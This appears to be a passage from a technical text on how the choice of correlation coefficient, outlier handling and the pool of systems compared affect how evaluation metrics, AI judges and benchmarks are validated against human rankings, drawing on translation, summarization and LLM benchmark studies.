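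Translation researchers noticed that the set of systems compared can change the result well before AI judges became common. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) reanalysed the 2019 WMT contest, which compared metrics by their Pearson correlation with human scores. The English–German data had 22 translation systems, two of them far worse than the rest.

| Metric | All 22 systems | Without the two outliers |
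|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| chrF | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |

BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, looks almost as good as the neural metric ESIM when the outliers are included, but the gap is much wider without them. YiSi-2's scores have no relation to human scores among the other 20 systems, so its correlation of 0.92 comes entirely from the outliers.

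Rank correlation limits this effect, because a terrible system can rank no lower than last. If a metric ordered the 20 ordinary systems at random and placed both outliers correctly, its expected tau would be 0.18 and its expected rho 0.25. Pearson's correlation has no such limit and approaches 1 as the outliers get worse. *Signal and Noise* (2025), which tests whether small models rank training data as large models do, describes tau as insensitive to outliers. That holds for one or two outliers, but four weak models out of eight raised tau to 0.79. Soft pairwise accuracy doesn't prevent this either, because it gives nearly full credit for every easy pair.

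Two bad systems out of 22 changed YiSi-2's result so much only because the contest used Pearson's correlation. The choice of coefficient therefore mattered as much in this study as the set of systems compared.

Mathur and colleagues recommend removing outliers before calculating Pearson's correlation. Their rule uses the median of the human scores $s$, because extreme scores distort the mean and standard deviation:

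1. Calculate $\text{MAD} = 1.483 \times \text{median}(|s - \text{median}(s)|)$.
2. For each system, calculate $z = (s - \text{median}(s))/\text{MAD}$.
3. Remove the system if $z$ is above 2.5 or below −2.5.

Suppose seven systems score 40, 70, 72, 73, 74, 75 and 77. The median is 73 and the MAD is about 3, so the weakest system has a $z$ of about −11 and the rule removes it. With the mean and standard deviation, its $z$ would be only −2.2, because the outlier inflates the standard deviation.

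The rule uses only human scores to identify outliers. A system on which the metric and people disagree widely may also look like an outlier, but it should stay in because the disagreement shows an error by the metric. The rule can still hide such errors. In the Gujarati–English data, most metrics scored a very poor system too high, and removing it raised YiSi-2's correlation from −0.57 to 0.82. Reporting the correlation both with and without outliers is safer.

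In the 2019 contest, correlations also often fell when the organisers kept only the top few systems, which raised the worry that metrics fail on the best systems. Mathur and colleagues checked this by moving a window of four systems up the ranking. For German–English, BLEU's correlation was 1 for the systems in second to fifth place and −1 for the top four. Windows lower down were just as unstable. They concluded that small groups of similar systems give unreliable correlations anywhere in the ranking, and that they couldn't tell from the data whether metrics are worse at the top. The same caution applies to the AI labels for the top 20 search systems.

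### Counting only close pairs

Removing outliers still leaves many pairs that are easy to rank. Another approach is to keep all the models but count only pairs that are close in score. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) did this for metrics that score summaries. It reported that published improvements averaged about half a point on ROUGE-1, a metric based on shared words, while the systems used to test ROUGE often differed by five points or more.

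On one data set of 16 systems, ROUGE-1's tau-b with human scores was 0.45 over all pairs but 0.08 over pairs within half a point of each other. On another, with 25 systems, it fell from 0.73 to 0. In the first data set, BERTScore, which compares word meanings, fell from 0.77 over all pairs to 0.42 over the closest fifth. That fifth contains only 24 pairs, so ROUGE-1's tau of 0.08 means it ordered 13 correctly and 11 incorrectly. The estimates are rough, but they cover differences of the size that researchers use ROUGE to judge.

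Gao and colleagues adapted this idea in their 2025 study of automatic system ranking and called the result controllable Kendall's tau. It selects pairs by human score, where the earlier version used the metric's own score. A pair counts only if it meets two conditions:

- The two models' Chatbot Arena ratings differ by at most a chosen threshold, $u$.
- The 95 per cent confidence intervals of the ratings do not overlap, so the human order is fairly certain.

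The formula is tau-b, restricted to these pairs:

$$\tau_u = \frac{C_u - D_u}{\sqrt{(C_u + D_u + T_{R,u})(C_u + D_u + T_{E,u})}}$$

The second condition rules out ties in the human ranking, so $T_{R,u}$ is always zero. In the example with four strong and four weak models, a small enough $u$ would leave only the pairs of strong models, and the expected value would return to zero.

Selecting by the metric's score shows how far to trust a small lead on that metric, while selecting by human score shows whether an evaluator can detect differences that people find small but real.

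Gao and colleagues tested AI judges on 18 models, which form 153 pairs. Nearly every judge's $\tau_u$ fell sharply as the threshold became smaller. With GPT-4o as the judge and one standard set of instructions, it fell by 0.25 for pairs about 40 Arena points apart. A 40-point gap means people prefer the better model only about 56 per cent of the time. The lowest threshold kept 5 per cent of pairs, or about eight. A single pair could therefore change the result by 0.25, so the general decline is more trustworthy than any one value at the lowest thresholds.

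The same study gives both rho and tau over all pairs, which makes it possible to compare the two effects. On its harder set of instructions, the three best judges were nearly level:

| Judge (pairwise comparisons) | Rho | Tau | Discordant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | **0.944** | 0.804 | 15 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.938 | **0.843** | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.934 | 0.817 | 14 |

GPT-4o ranks first by rho and last by tau because it reversed more pairs of models than the other judges did, but the models in those pairs were closer in rank. Which judge comes first therefore depends on the coefficient, though the judges differ by only a few pairs. The set of models matters more than the coefficient when testing whether any of these judges can compare similar models.

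Close pairs can also show differences between evaluators that easy pairs hide. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021) measured pairwise accuracy on 3,344 pairs of translation systems, then on only the pairs whose human scores differed significantly, and finally on only those with a human p-value between 0.05 and 0.001, which leaves out both the doubtful and the easiest pairs.

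| Pairs counted | Number | COMET | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,344 | 83.4% | 75.6% | 74.6% |
| Human p-value below 0.05 | 1,717 | 96.5% | 89.5% | 88.2% |
| Human p-value between 0.05 and 0.001 | 541 | 90.6% | 75.0% | 74.3% |

The choice of pairs changes COMET's accuracy by 13 percentage points but does not change the order of these three metrics. COMET's lead over BLEU grows from about 8 points to 16 in the last row. On the 1,627 pairs without a significant human difference, COMET's accuracy works out at about 70 per cent. That is well above chance, so leaving those pairs out removes some useful information as well as noise.

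### Agreement between benchmarks

When both rankings come from benchmarks, the models compared are often whichever ones appear in both. Perlitz and colleagues studied how much this affects the result, using dozens of benchmarks and more than 200 models.

One study compared Chatbot Arena with three other benchmarks (BBH, MMLU and Alpaca v2) over the top 5, 10 and 15 models on Arena, and the conclusion depended on how many models were included. Two benchmarks can agree well over a wide range of models but poorly over the leaders, and the top three are almost never the same across benchmarks. To separate the effect of models being close in rank from the effect of their being near the top, the study also sampled groups of neighbouring models from anywhere in the ranking. Benchmarks agreed less on these groups than on random groups of the same size, especially when the groups were small. Closeness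 in rank therefore reduces agreement on its own, though the study also found that agreement declined towards the top.

Small pools also give erratic results. With few models, the standard deviation of tau across random selections approached 0.25, and tau between Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99. For example, *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), which tests models in European languages, compared rankings of five models. Its ranking had a tau of 0.60 with Arena, 0.40 with GPQA Diamond, 0.20 with Humanity's Last Exam and 0.00 with BrowseComp. Five models form ten pairs, so these values represent two, three, four and five discordant pairs, and the researchers rightly call them descriptive.

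The choice of reference benchmark made a similar difference. Across 20 randomly chosen models, Alpaca v2 had a tau of 0.82 with Arena but 0.57 with MT-Bench, although both references are supposed to measure similar abilities. Arena's agreement with other benchmarks ranged from 0.36 with Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard to 0.87 with MT-Bench.

The choice between tau and Pearson's correlation had a more predictable effect. Across all pairs of benchmarks, the two followed the line

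$$\text{Pearson} \approx 0.86\,\tau + 0.21$$

with an $r^2$ of 0.85. A Pearson correlation of 0.8 therefore corresponds to a tau of about 0.69, so these two coefficients also need different cut-offs. But the coefficient mostly shifted all the results together, while the pool and the reference could make one pair of benchmarks look closer than another.

Perlitz and colleagues make four recommendations:

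- Combine all suitable reference benchmarks into one by averaging the models' win rates.
- Use at least ten models, chosen at random from the full range of quality.
- Report agreement for groups of different sizes, such as 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring models.
- Judge a result against the agreement that other benchmarks reach with the same reference, and accept it if it is no more than one standard deviation below their average.

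They measured how much their advice reduces the standard deviation of the results:

| Advice followed | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.31 |
| Combined reference | 0.23 |
| Choice of coefficient | 0.23 |
| Choice of models | 0.20 |
| All three | 0.10 |

The choice of models helped most, but not by much. More stable results aren't necessarily more useful. A random selection from the full range contains many easy pairs, which make tau higher and steadier, so the third recommendation is essential for anyone choosing among the leading models. The rule for accepting a result is also lenient. If agreement scores were normally distributed, about 84 per cent of benchmarks would pass, however poor they were as a group.

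More recent data show that benchmarks can disagree even when the pool of models is large and varied. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks. Tau averaged 0.52 across the 276 pairs of benchmarks, so on average two benchmarks ordered about 76 per cent of model pairs the same way. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, which should have provided many pairs that were easy to order. Benchmarks for the same skill agreed only slightly more, with an average tau of 0.54 for language understanding and 0.55 for mathematics.

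Zhang and colleagues suspected that some models had seen more material like the test questions during training, so they fine-tuned every model on each benchmark's own training data before testing it. The average tau rose to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. The average tau for NQ-Open, a question-answering benchmark that had agreed least with the others, rose from 0.23 to 0.74. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar improvement on mathematics benchmarks with a method that needs no training data.

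The pool and the coefficient were the same before and after fine-tuning, so neither can explain the rise of 0.24. The most likely cause is unequal preparation. But the pool still affects how to interpret the 0.76. After fine-tuning, a single factor explained 86 per cent of the variation in scores, and it rose with the amount of computation used to train each model. Much of the agreement may therefore come from large models beating small ones on every benchmark. Tau would probably be lower among models of similar size, and someone choosing among them would need to calculate it for those models alone.
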